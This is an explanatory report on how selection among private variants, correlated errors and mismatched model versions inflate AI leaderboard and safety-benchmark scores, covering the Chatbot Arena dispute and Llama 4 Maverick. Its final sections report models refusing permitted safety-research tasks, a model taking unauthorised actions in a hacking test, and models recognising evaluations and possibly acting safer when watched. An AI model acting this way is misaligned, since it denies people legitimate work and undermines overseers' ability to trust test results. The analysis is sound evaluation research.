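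expected best score = true mean + standard error × √(1 − ρ) × a(k).

A correlation of 0.5 leaves 71% of the gain, 0.75 leaves half, and 0.9 leaves 32%. At a correlation of 1, all the variants get the same score, so extra tries add nothing.

Sharing prompts does not push the correlation ρ to 1, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a score into the variance from choosing a set of prompts and the variance from sampling one answer to each. If a developer submits identical copies of a model on the same prompts, ρ is the variance from choosing prompts divided by the total.

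Two models with the same 2% violation rate can therefore differ greatly in how much luck can affect their scores. If a model always fails on the same 2% of prompts, its copies all get identical scores and ρ is 1. If it has a 2% chance of failing on each prompt, its copies fail independently and ρ is 0. A model that fails half the time on 4% of prompts, and never on the rest, has ρ = 0.49.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides direct evidence that models' answers to safety tests vary. Larsen gave four fairly small open models the same 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings, combining five random seeds with four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) under different settings. Even at temperature zero, where the output should hardly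 vary, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds. Some of those changes came from the grader. The overall violation rate will vary much less than the individual labels, because many of the changes cancel out, but a developer could still get different scores by submitting the same model twice.

Developers' variants usually aren't identical, and the best measurements of how alike their errors are come from capability tests. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) found that the average correlation within 12 families of related models on the Open LLM Leaderboard ran from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71. The correlation was lower in most of the families they trained themselves, with medians of 0.42 to 0.58. They calculate that 27 variants increase the lead needed to be convincing by as much as 5 to 19 independent tries would, depending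 on the correlation.

These numbers depend heavily on how a board combines its tests. In one of Yang and Chen's families, the correlation between variants was 0.90 for their answers to all the questions pooled, but only 0.46 for their leaderboard scores. The score gave equal weight to a maths test with 1,319 questions and a general knowledge test with 14,042. About 91% of the score's noise came from the maths test, where the variants were less alike.

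The same could happen to a safety index that averages tests of different lengths. If the index weights a 200-prompt test and a 12,000-prompt test equally, and a model has the same violation rate on both, the short test contributes about 98% of the noise variance. A developer choosing among variants would mostly be choosing by their scores on the short test.

### When some variants really are safer

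Developers test several variants because some are better than others, and picking the variant with the highest score often finds a better model. The published gain is then partly real and partly inflated.

Let s be the standard deviation of the variants' true violation rates, and e the standard deviation of each variant's own measurement noise, which is the standard error × √(1 − ρ). If both are roughly normal, the winner's measured lead over the average variant is about

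a(k) × √(s² + e²).

A share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real, and the rest is inflation. Hu and Tang (2026) derive this split in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* and note that plant and animal breeders have long used the same equation. When a breeder keeps only the heaviest animals, their offspring are heavier than average, but by less than the parents were, because some of the parents were heavy by luck.

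Suppose ten variants have true violation rates that average 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and their measurement errors are independent.

| Test used to pick the winner | Winner's published rate | Winner's true rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 prompts | about 0.97% | about 1.42% |
| 12,000 prompts | about 1.21% | about 1.25% |

Choosing a model by the shorter test yields a better score but a worse model. On 1,000 prompts, 44% of the winner's lead is inflation, compared with 6% on 12,000.

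Hu and Tang checked the split on capability tasks such as sorting bank customers' queries and solving maths problems. Language models wrote four new versions of an instruction at a time. Hu and Tang picked the best version on one set of questions, then measured its lead again on another set. When they chose using only 16 questions, the share of the lead that was real ranged from 1% to 51% across nine setups. Across all the test sizes they tried, the formula's prediction of that share was off by about 6 percentage points on average. The formula tended to overestimate the share when a few of the rewrites did disastrously, because the bell curve it assumes does not allow for many extreme cases.

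The optimizer's curse is smaller when the variants truly differ by a lot, because the best one then wins without luck. In the three-option example in Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), the estimate for the chosen option overstates its value by 0.85 standard errors if all three are equal. If each option is one standard error better than the next, the overstatement falls to 0.54, and the analyst picks the truly best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard errors, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Because of a mistake in the simulation, the original paper gave an overstatement of only 0.22, rather than 0.54, for a spacing of one standard error.

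Testing the winning variant on fresh prompts removes the inflation in its score, on average, while preserving any real advantage. If the variant won partly because the first test happened to miss its weak spots, a new test is unlikely to miss them to the same extent, but the variant's true violation rate stays the same. In the 1,000-prompt example, the winner would score about 1.42% on a new test. Rerunning the old prompts would not be enough, because it would generate new answers but still use a set of prompts that may have favored the winner by chance.

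Private testing therefore doesn't always inflate the published score. It does when the developer publishes the same score it used to choose a variant. If the developer chooses a variant on practice prompts, and the organiser then tests it once on different prompts and publishes the result regardless, the choice doesn't inflate the published score. Tuning the next variant in response to earlier scores causes further problems, which this formula does not cover.

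A "real" gain here is one that would recur on more prompts of the same kind, marked by the same grader. It doesn't guarantee a safer product. AILuminate's grader accepts medical advice with a suitable disclaimer, so a variant that adds more disclaimers would have a lower violation rate on any number of fresh prompts, but its users could still get bad advice. A variant could also win because its writing style triggers fewer false alarms from the grader.

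Weak models can also look safe because they misunderstand requests. When MLCommons piloted a test that combined images with text, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems appeared "safe by accident" for this reason. Choosing the variant with the lowest violation rate could favour this kind of failure.

A real gain against simple prompts may also be of little use against a determined attacker. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, which adapted its prompts to the model under attack. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. AILuminate's single-turn prompts don't measure resistance to adaptive attacks, so a developer that uses them to select a model might gain no such resistance.

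### Repeated tries at a pass mark

When a leaderboard publishes grades, a small amount of luck can have a large effect. Suppose an entry has a 10% chance on each try of reaching a higher grade than it deserves. Over ten independent tries, its chance of getting the higher grade at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With two tries the chance is 19%, and with 27 it is 94%.

Correlation between the variants' errors lowers this chance too. At a correlation of 0.7, close to Yang and Chen's median, the chance over ten tries falls from 65% to about 31%, which is still three times the chance for a single entry.

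AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", shows how this could work on a safety board. A system with a true violation rate of 0.15%, 1.5 times the 0.1% limit, would average 18 violations. It would still have about a 9% chance of getting the 12 or fewer needed for an "Excellent", and a 62% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tries. A system closer to a grade boundary needs fewer tries. For the earlier system with a true rate of 1.05%, three tries raise the chance of a "Very Good" from about 30% to about 66%.

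These calculations show what would happen if a developer could take the official test repeatedly and publish only its best result. They are not evidence that any developer has done so on AILuminate.

### Which safety scores are most exposed

Low violation rates are good news about a model, but they make its score easier to improve by luck. The standard error as a fraction of the rate itself is about

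1 / √(expected number of violations).

The number of violations therefore matters more than the number of prompts. On 12,000 prompts, a 2% violation rate gives a relative error of 6%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the expected number of violations falls to 12 and the relative error rises to 29%. Relative error is the relevant measure for most AILuminate grades because they compare a system with the reference. As models become safer, a test of fixed length distinguishes between them less reliably.

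Selection can distort scores on single hazards more than overall scores because each hazard has fewer prompts, and it can do so even when a developer tests only one variant. On AILuminate, a system with a true violation rate of 2% on all twelve hazards would, on average, have a measured rate of about 1.3% on its best one. An advertisement that mentioned only that hazard would overstate the system's safety.

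Luck probably affects results more on some hazards than on others. In an exploratory breakdown by keyword, Larsen found that 89% of copyright-related prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed on a label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. The keyword groups are rough and the self-harm group is tiny, but the pattern makes sense because models have clearer training on self-harm than on when quoting a text becomes a violation. If it holds for larger models, a developer has more to gain from repeated tries on intellectual property than on self-harm.

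For many entries the effect is too small to matter. If the reference rate on AILuminate is 2%, a system whose true rate is also 2% earns a "Good" overall. Even the best of 27 independent tries would have a measured rate of about 1.75%, well above the 1% maximum for "Very Good". A try would have to land almost eight standard errors below the true rate to reach 1% by luck alone, which would essentially never happen.

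## The Chatbot Arena dispute over private testing

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 and ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The site then reveals the names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking. The organisers turn the votes into Elo-type scores. They later renamed the site LMArena, and it is now called Arena.

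Arena's main ranking measures which answers people prefer, not how safe they are. A user who asks for something dangerous may well vote for the model that provides it. The dispute is still relevant to safety leaderboards because researchers documented private testing on Arena in unusual detail, and the organisers replied with their own calculations.

### Twenty-seven variants from Meta

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, draws on records of about 2 million battles (Arena's term for its comparisons) involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of these records were public. To find private variants, the researchers also collected 5,800 random battles from the live site between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity.

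Singh and colleagues traced 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten. On Arena's separate board for models that handle images, Meta had another 16, making 43 in total. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none. Meta then made one model public. It was an experimental version of Llama 4, and it took second place, according to the paper's conference abstract.

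The researchers could not see the private variants' final scores, so they couldn't check whether Meta published its highest scorer or measure how much Meta gained by choosing which variant to publish. Later writers are less careful about this. Yang and Chen, for example, write that Meta released the best of the 27, which is plausible but goes beyond the evidence.

Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing was older and more widespread. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it with another model the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that a developer is unlikely to top the board twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. That may be right, though the same pattern would appear if a developer happened to finish two models a week apart.

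*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates how much private testing could raise a model's score by simulating families of up to 50 variants with an average true score of 1200. The simulation generated battles, fitted scores to them, and recorded the highest score in each family. The second version of the paper gives two different results. In the summary of findings, ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text 20 variants raise it by only about 50. More variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures cannot describe the same simulation. The 100-point figure may be left over from the first version, since the organisers' criticism of that version also mentions a 100-point gain.

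### Two tests on the live site

The researchers also entered private variants of Aya Vision, a family of models from Cohere, where several of the researchers work. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of the smaller model without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. They stopped at two to avoid taking too much of the voters' time. They also submitted two different versions of the larger model, both of which had been serious candidates for release.

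| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya Vision 32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

The numbers after each score show how far its uncertainty interval extends on either side. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each copy of the smaller model had a standard error of about 11 points. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore unsurprising, but it shows that a developer can move up several places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score.

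The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to explain by chance. If the models were equally good, a gap that size would appear only about 3% of the time. At least some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much users liked them.

### The organisers' reply

LMArena rejected most of this. It pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap, so the test gives no evidence that one copy would truly rank above the other. It also complained that the researchers had left out the intervals, although the second version of the paper includes them.

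The organisers also ran their own simulation using real Arena data, and estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers had simply drawn scores from a bell curve whose width they chose. A wider curve produces a larger gain, regardless of what happens on Arena. The simulation in the paper's second version generates battles and fits scores to them, which answers part of this objection, but the researchers still had to assume how much the variants truly differ.

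According to LMArena, any remaining bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. It also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Large labs tested more, it said, because they built more models. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

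The count for Cohere is weaker evidence than it seems, because Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before their experiment. LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear. Perhaps every developer was allowed to test privately, but only some knew they could.

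LMArena's last argument was that private testing is useful. It wrote that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that users benefit when developers release the better model.

### Checking the size of the gain

The expected-maximum formula can test the organisers' 11 points. For a model that wins about half its battles, the win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n after n votes. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Elo points, so the score's standard error is roughly

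347/√n points.

With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points. The best of 50 equally good variants scores on average 2.25 standard errors above their true score, a gain of about 14 points. The organisers' figure is a little lower, but this calculation is rough. It treats every vote as a win or a loss, but real votes include ties, which add less noise. It also assumes evenly matched opponents, and lopsided battles would increase the error.

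| Identical variants tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Gain with 10,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

The organisers are therefore about right on the size of the effect when variants are identical. But overlapping intervals do not show that selection is harmless, because picking the best of k variants exploits the chance variation those intervals describe. A 14-point gain is also enough to matter where models are close together, since four models scored between Cohere's identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

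The claim that fresh votes remove the bias is correct in the long run, but how quickly they do so depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose a developer picks the best of 50 identical variants after 3,000 votes each, gaining 14 points. If those votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 fresh votes reduce the inflation to about 9 points, and about 18,000 reduce it to 2. Dropping the old votes would remove the inflation immediately but make the score noisier for a while. If they are kept, the inflation is greatest at launch, which is probably when most people look at the score.

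### Do real differences count as bias?

The rest of the disagreement is mostly about what counts as bias. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with different true scores, while the organisers simulated identical variants. The first simulation measures the developer's whole gain from choosing among variants, and the second measures only the part due to luck.

If the variants truly differ, the best of 20 has an expected lead over the average variant of 1.87 times the combined standard deviation of true scores and measurement error. A 50-point lead therefore implies a combined standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, measurement error has a standard deviation of only 6.3 points. Because variances add, the true scores must have a standard deviation of about 26. About 94% of the winner's lead would then be real. Choosing among 20 variants would have raised the published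 score by 50 points, but that score would overstate the winner's true score by only about 3.

*Feedback on Figure 7* makes this distinction and treats only the luck as bias. This seems right for someone deciding which chatbot to use. If the developer sells the same variant that is on the leaderboard, it doesn't matter to the user how many others the developer rejected.

Singh and colleagues are more concerned with competition between developers. In another simulation, they compared two families of models, one slightly weaker on average than the other. The weaker family's developer tested several variants and published the best, while the other developer submitted just one. The weaker family ranked higher. A reader using the table to compare companies would draw the wrong conclusion, even if every score were accurate. Opening private testing to everyone only partly solves this, because a small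 lab may not have 27 variants to test.

Even a real improvement on Arena may not carry over to other tests. Private testing gives developers users' prompts as well as scores. When the researchers went from testing one private variant to testing three, the share of Arena prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To measure the effect of training on this kind of data, they trained three versions of a small language model with different shares of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The version whose training data was 70% from Arena won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the 70% version scored 65.9%, slightly below the 66.5% of the version trained without Arena data.

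LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test graded by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with live voters. This is a fair objection about the exact numbers, but the experiment still supports the weaker claim that a model can improve a great deal on Arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable.

### The 56-point estimate

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a larger figure for the effect of luck. MLCommons, which runs AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work. In the discussion, Messing writes that submitting the best of 27 variants inflates Arena scores by 56 points, and that better measurement cuts this to 32. Both figures are for a hypothetical version of the Arena in which language models replace the human voters.

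The estimates use 4,676 real Arena battles, with a median of only 163 per model. Messing had three language models judge each battle using five differently worded instructions, then resampled the battles to see how much the scores varied. Messing also projected the results to 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live site.

| Who judges the answers | Gain from 27 variants, small sample | Gain from 27 variants, 3,464 votes per model |
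| --- | --- | --- |
| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| One language model, one set of instructions | 56 points | 41 points |
| Three language models, five sets of instructions | 32 points | 7 points |

For human voters with a realistic number of votes, the estimate is 10 points, close to the 12 points from the simple formula. Messing therefore broadly supports the organisers on the role of luck in Arena as it actually operates.

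The 41 points in the middle row are more relevant to boards that use an automated grader. Running more battles averages out the luck of which prompts come up, but not the quirks of one grader following one set of instructions. The estimate assumes that a developer can take advantage of the choice of grader, which is realistic when developers run a benchmark themselves and can try several setups. If an organiser fixes the grader in advance, its general strictness affects all variants equally, so the developer can benefit only from variants that happen to suit that grader.

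### What Arena allows now

Arena still lets developers test privately and keep the results to themselves. The rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April. The version online in October, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the main terms. An unreleased model appears under an anonymous label until it has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000) or the developer withdraws it. Arena then sends the results to the developer privately and removes the model from the site.

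The organisers did carry out much of what they had promised in 2025, with some changes.

| Issue | Plan in the 2025 reply | Rule in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private variants | State openly that every developer may test several | Several allowed, with no limit except the site's capacity |
| Provisional scores | Mark a score until the model has 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer tested more than ten variants at once | Mark the score of any model first tested anonymously until it has "enough fresh votes" |
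| Retired models | Mark them clearly | Keep a public list of them |

Arena introduced the provisional label, which it calls "preliminary", on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label covers more models than originally planned, because a developer no longer has to test more than ten variants to trigger it. But without a stated number of votes, outsiders can't tell when Arena should remove the label. The label also doesn't show how many variants the developer tried.

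The rules don't say whether votes from before a model's release stay in its score. Arena can leave out older votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four of its boards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason in the changelog. If Arena routinely excluded pre-release votes for privately tested models, a variant chosen partly because of lucky votes in testing would not keep that advantage in its public score, and developers would not have to reveal the variants they rejected.

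Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to battles between models that meet often, to make up for showing some models more than others. Arena says this keeps its scores unbiased however often it shows each model. Even if so, the reweighting can't correct for variants whose scores nobody published.

Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. A developer can therefore withdraw a model only before releasing it. Arena has not adopted the researchers' proposals to publish every private result and cap the number of variants.

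Arena also has a financial reason to keep developers happy. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, and its customers include the labs whose models Arena ranks. This doesn't show that Arena has changed a score for a customer, but it makes it harder for outsiders to trust results they can't see.

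### What carries over to safety boards

The Arena dispute shows that large developers will test many variants on a public board if the rules let them. A safety board that offers private practice gives them a similar opportunity. However, AILuminate publishes scores from a separate official run, so a lucky practice score does not go straight into its table, as a lucky private score can on Arena.

The size of the gain on Arena does not apply directly to fixed safety tests. Each variant on Arena gets its own prompts and voters, so the variants' errors are nearly independent. On a fixed safety test, the variants share prompts, so their errors are correlated. At the median correlation of 0.71 from Yang and Chen, selecting from identical variants would raise the score only about 54% as much as it would with independent errors.

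A fixed safety test, however, has no constant supply of fresh votes to protect against inflated scores. If an organiser tests a model once and leaves the score up, any inflation stays until somebody tests the model again.

The argument that private testing helps developers find their best model is also weaker for safety tests that do not score usefulness, such as AILuminate. Arena's voters can vote against an unhelpful answer.

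In Messing's study, three language models graded 141 responses to public demonstration prompts from the AILuminate safety test. About 73% of the variance in the average score came from the choice of grader and how it interacted with the prompts and instructions. Using three graders and three sets of instructions would cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost. The sample was small and the graders were not the ones MLCommons uses, but the result suggests that a developer could gain by finding variants that suit one grader, and that a longer test wouldn't prevent this.

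Some weaknesses are specific to leaderboards where models compete head to head. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses Arena data to show that adding ten copies of another, well-chosen model can raise a target model by as many as 15 places. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises a concern about developers entering many versions of nearly the same model. This concern also applies to other kinds of leaderboard, because whenever scores are noisy, developers can select the version that happened to score highest.

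On 8 October 2026, Arena launched its own safety leaderboard, the Alignment Index. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it tracks three kinds of misconduct by AI agents: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions, an average of about 3,300 per model. Because users bring their own tasks, the errors of different variants should be nearly independent, as they are in Arena's battles.

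Arena's rules for unreleased models make no exception for agents, so a developer might be able to test agent variants privately too. The data from Singh and colleagues end in April 2025 and can't show whether anyone has. If a developer tested 27 identical variants, each with 3,300 sessions and a true misconduct rate of 2%, the lowest measured rate would be about 1.5%.

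## Which version of a model is tested

Meta publicly released a different version of Llama 4 from the experimental one that took second place on Chatbot Arena. Even a score that owes nothing to luck can mislead if it belongs to a different version from the one people use. Collecting more prompts or votes doesn't fix this, because it only makes the score for the tested version more precise.

### What can differ from the product

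An entry can differ from the product in at least six ways:

- the checkpoint, if the developer kept training after the test
- the system prompt, which can make the same model more or less cautious
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature or how long the model reasons before answering
- external filters, which check prompts or answers outside the model
- the access route, since an app and a developer interface may add different instructions and filters
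- later updates to a model already on sale

OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026, describe several differences between the tested model and the product. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on its own testing, gives results for disallowed content from tests run without the product's system-level safeguards, to show how the model behaves by itself. The product adds classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. ChatGPT also restricts sexual content and gore for users OpenAI believes are under 18.

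For an update in August, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most use, and capabilities at the highest, to find their upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but the safety and capability results therefore describe different configurations. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) mostly used its safety tests of GPT-5.5 as a proxy for tests of GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that runs more computation in parallel on the same model. It tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could matter.

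Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Mythos is more permissive, mainly on biology and cybersecurity, so a result for one may not hold for the other on those subjects.

A mismatch can also make a product look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the earlier Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Fable 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is a serious finding about the model, but it does not show how often Fable 5 would do the same with its safeguards on.

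### How long an AILuminate grade stays informative

MLCommons counts any change to the path from prompt to response, even a new temperature setting, as creating a new system under test. The path can include several language models or none, plus filters, document retrieval and any other intermediate step. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that the benchmark can grade a model with or without filters. Mistral received two grades this way.

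Under this definition, a grade no longer applies to a product once the developer changes anything that affects its answers. Someone who downloads an open model can keep the tested version, but a customer of a hosted chatbot usually can't, and may not know when it changes. MLCommons tests systems without seeing their code, so it would not automatically know either.

In its FAQ, MLCommons answers the question of how long a score is valid by saying only that every official score belongs to a specific release of the benchmark. This identifies the version of the test but sets no expiry date for the grade. Developers may advertise a published grade under the MLCommons messaging guidelines, but once a product is updated, it is strictly a different system from the one tested, even if it keeps the same name.

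A small change matters most near a grade boundary. Suppose a system has a true violation rate of 0.8% when it is tested, and the limit for "Very Good" is 1%. Each later update changes the rate at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. After n updates, the total change has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √n points. The chance that the rate is then above the limit is about 2% after one update, 16% after four and 25% after nine.

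The drift in this example is invented, and real updates may cause less. OpenAI compares new models with recent snapshots of its old ones, and warns that the old models' scores "may vary slightly" from those published earlier. But an update can also fix a known problem or introduce a new one. MLCommons accepts that it must keep updating AILuminate to reflect the latest versions of models.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

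Meta announced Llama 4 in early April 2025 and released models including Maverick, which anyone could download. The announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, credited a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out that this version was optimised for conversation and was not the one available to users.

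The entry's name was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Meta had labelled it correctly and that the board did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta didn't say that the score was for a different model from the one people could download. AI researchers noticed the discrepancy and accused the company of trying to manipulate the leaderboard.

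LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, including the prompts, answers and users' choices. In these battles, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The Decoder (2025) took this style as a sign that Meta had tuned the model for the benchmark.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a custom model optimised for human preference, and promised to change its own policies and add the public version to the board.

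The public version of Maverick ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AiNews. Neowin described these older models as "months-old rivals".

Meta said that it experiments with many versions. It told The Verge that the entry was a chat-optimised version and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. A Meta executive denied manipulating the scores.

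A few weeks later, in its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena wrote that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. This seems to conflict with the Maverick entry, which had a public score although users could not download that version. LMArena may have assumed that the experimental and public versions were the same, which would fit its complaint that Meta should have been clearer.

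Private testing alone can't explain the fall in rank. Meta tested 27 variants before the release, but if all 27 were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, picking the highest-scoring one would add only about 13 points. Voters probably did prefer the experimental version. Its score was misleading because readers took it for the score of another model.

Chatbot Arena measures what users like, so the case does not show how much a safety score could change in the same way. A developer could do something similar on a safety leaderboard by submitting a model with a stricter system prompt or an extra filter that the product doesn't have.

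### Safety tests on unfinished models

Outside evaluators who test models for safety often get a version that is never released. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects public statements about this from developers and evaluators. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the details deserve some caution. The first five rows below draw on miclchen's collection.

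| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | What the evaluator had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint, for 7 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | An early snapshot, 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | A pre-release snapshot, for 8 days from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints, 12 and 10 days before release |
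| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints, for 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | METR | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |

For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, at most one of the two checkpoints could have been the released version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the final checkpoint.

These arrangements exist because evaluators need time before the release, and developers keep improving the model until shortly before that date. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. A developer that gave evaluators that long would have to leave its finished model unchanged for four weeks or let them test an older version, so more testing time can mean a larger gap between the tested version and the released one.

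The developers and evaluators also disclosed the mismatch. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, calls its snapshot "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview" so readers can tell it from the final Opus 4.5. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a developer picked a checkpoint because it would score well. Meta's entry is different because Meta had optimised it for human preference, which Chatbot Arena measures.

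Disclosing which version of a model was tested doesn't settle whether the results apply to the released version. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 covered both a near-final checkpoint and the released model. In the section *Scope of testing*, OpenAI described the changes between them as incremental improvements, such as better instruction following, and concluded that the earlier frontier tests still applied. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objected that the reported tests were largely not of o1, and thought some of the scores were too poor to be credible even for an earlier checkpoint. Rerunning the main tests on the released model would have settled whether the earlier results still applied.

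Unfinished models are also worth testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late to catch dangers that arise while a developer is using a model internally. This is a strong argument for oversight during development, but someone deciding which chatbot to buy needs test results for the released version.

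### Checkpoints that refuse too much

A checkpoint doesn't have to refuse everything to benefit from AILuminate's lack of a usefulness score.

Suppose a model has a violation rate of p, and a more cautious checkpoint refuses an extra share r of all requests that sound risky, whether or not they are harmful. Its violation rate falls to

p × (1 − r).

With p at 2%, refusing 60% of these requests lowers the rate to 0.8%, which is enough for "Very Good" if the reference rate is 2%. But the checkpoint also refuses 60% of the innocent questions that sound risky, and those refusals don't affect its grade.

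Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure this problem. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with its original system prompt and 14% without it. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so a developer can change how often a model refuses without retraining it.

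*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on both harmful and harmless prompts. Models that rejected more of the harmful prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. A ranking based only on violations would therefore partly reflect how much models refuse overall. Both studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones may distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones much better.

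Refusal still complicates safety results for more recent models. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that none of the three Claude models tested sabotaged safety research while working as coding assistants. But Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot frequently refused certain safety research tasks, giving reasons such as concern about being involved in their own training. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses to start, so the absence of sabotage is weaker evidence when refusals are common.

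Filters can similarly lower a developer's score on a board like Artificial Analysis' index, which also scores answers to harmless requests. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It admits that they can also hinder legitimate users, who can retry their prompts on a less capable model.

### Checkpoints that recognise tests

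A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests may try to look harmless until its developer releases it.

The most advanced models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. In 96% of episodes in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*. Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily change what a model does, so Anthropic's own audit counted only transcripts in which signals inside the model linked test awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives that share as 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models.

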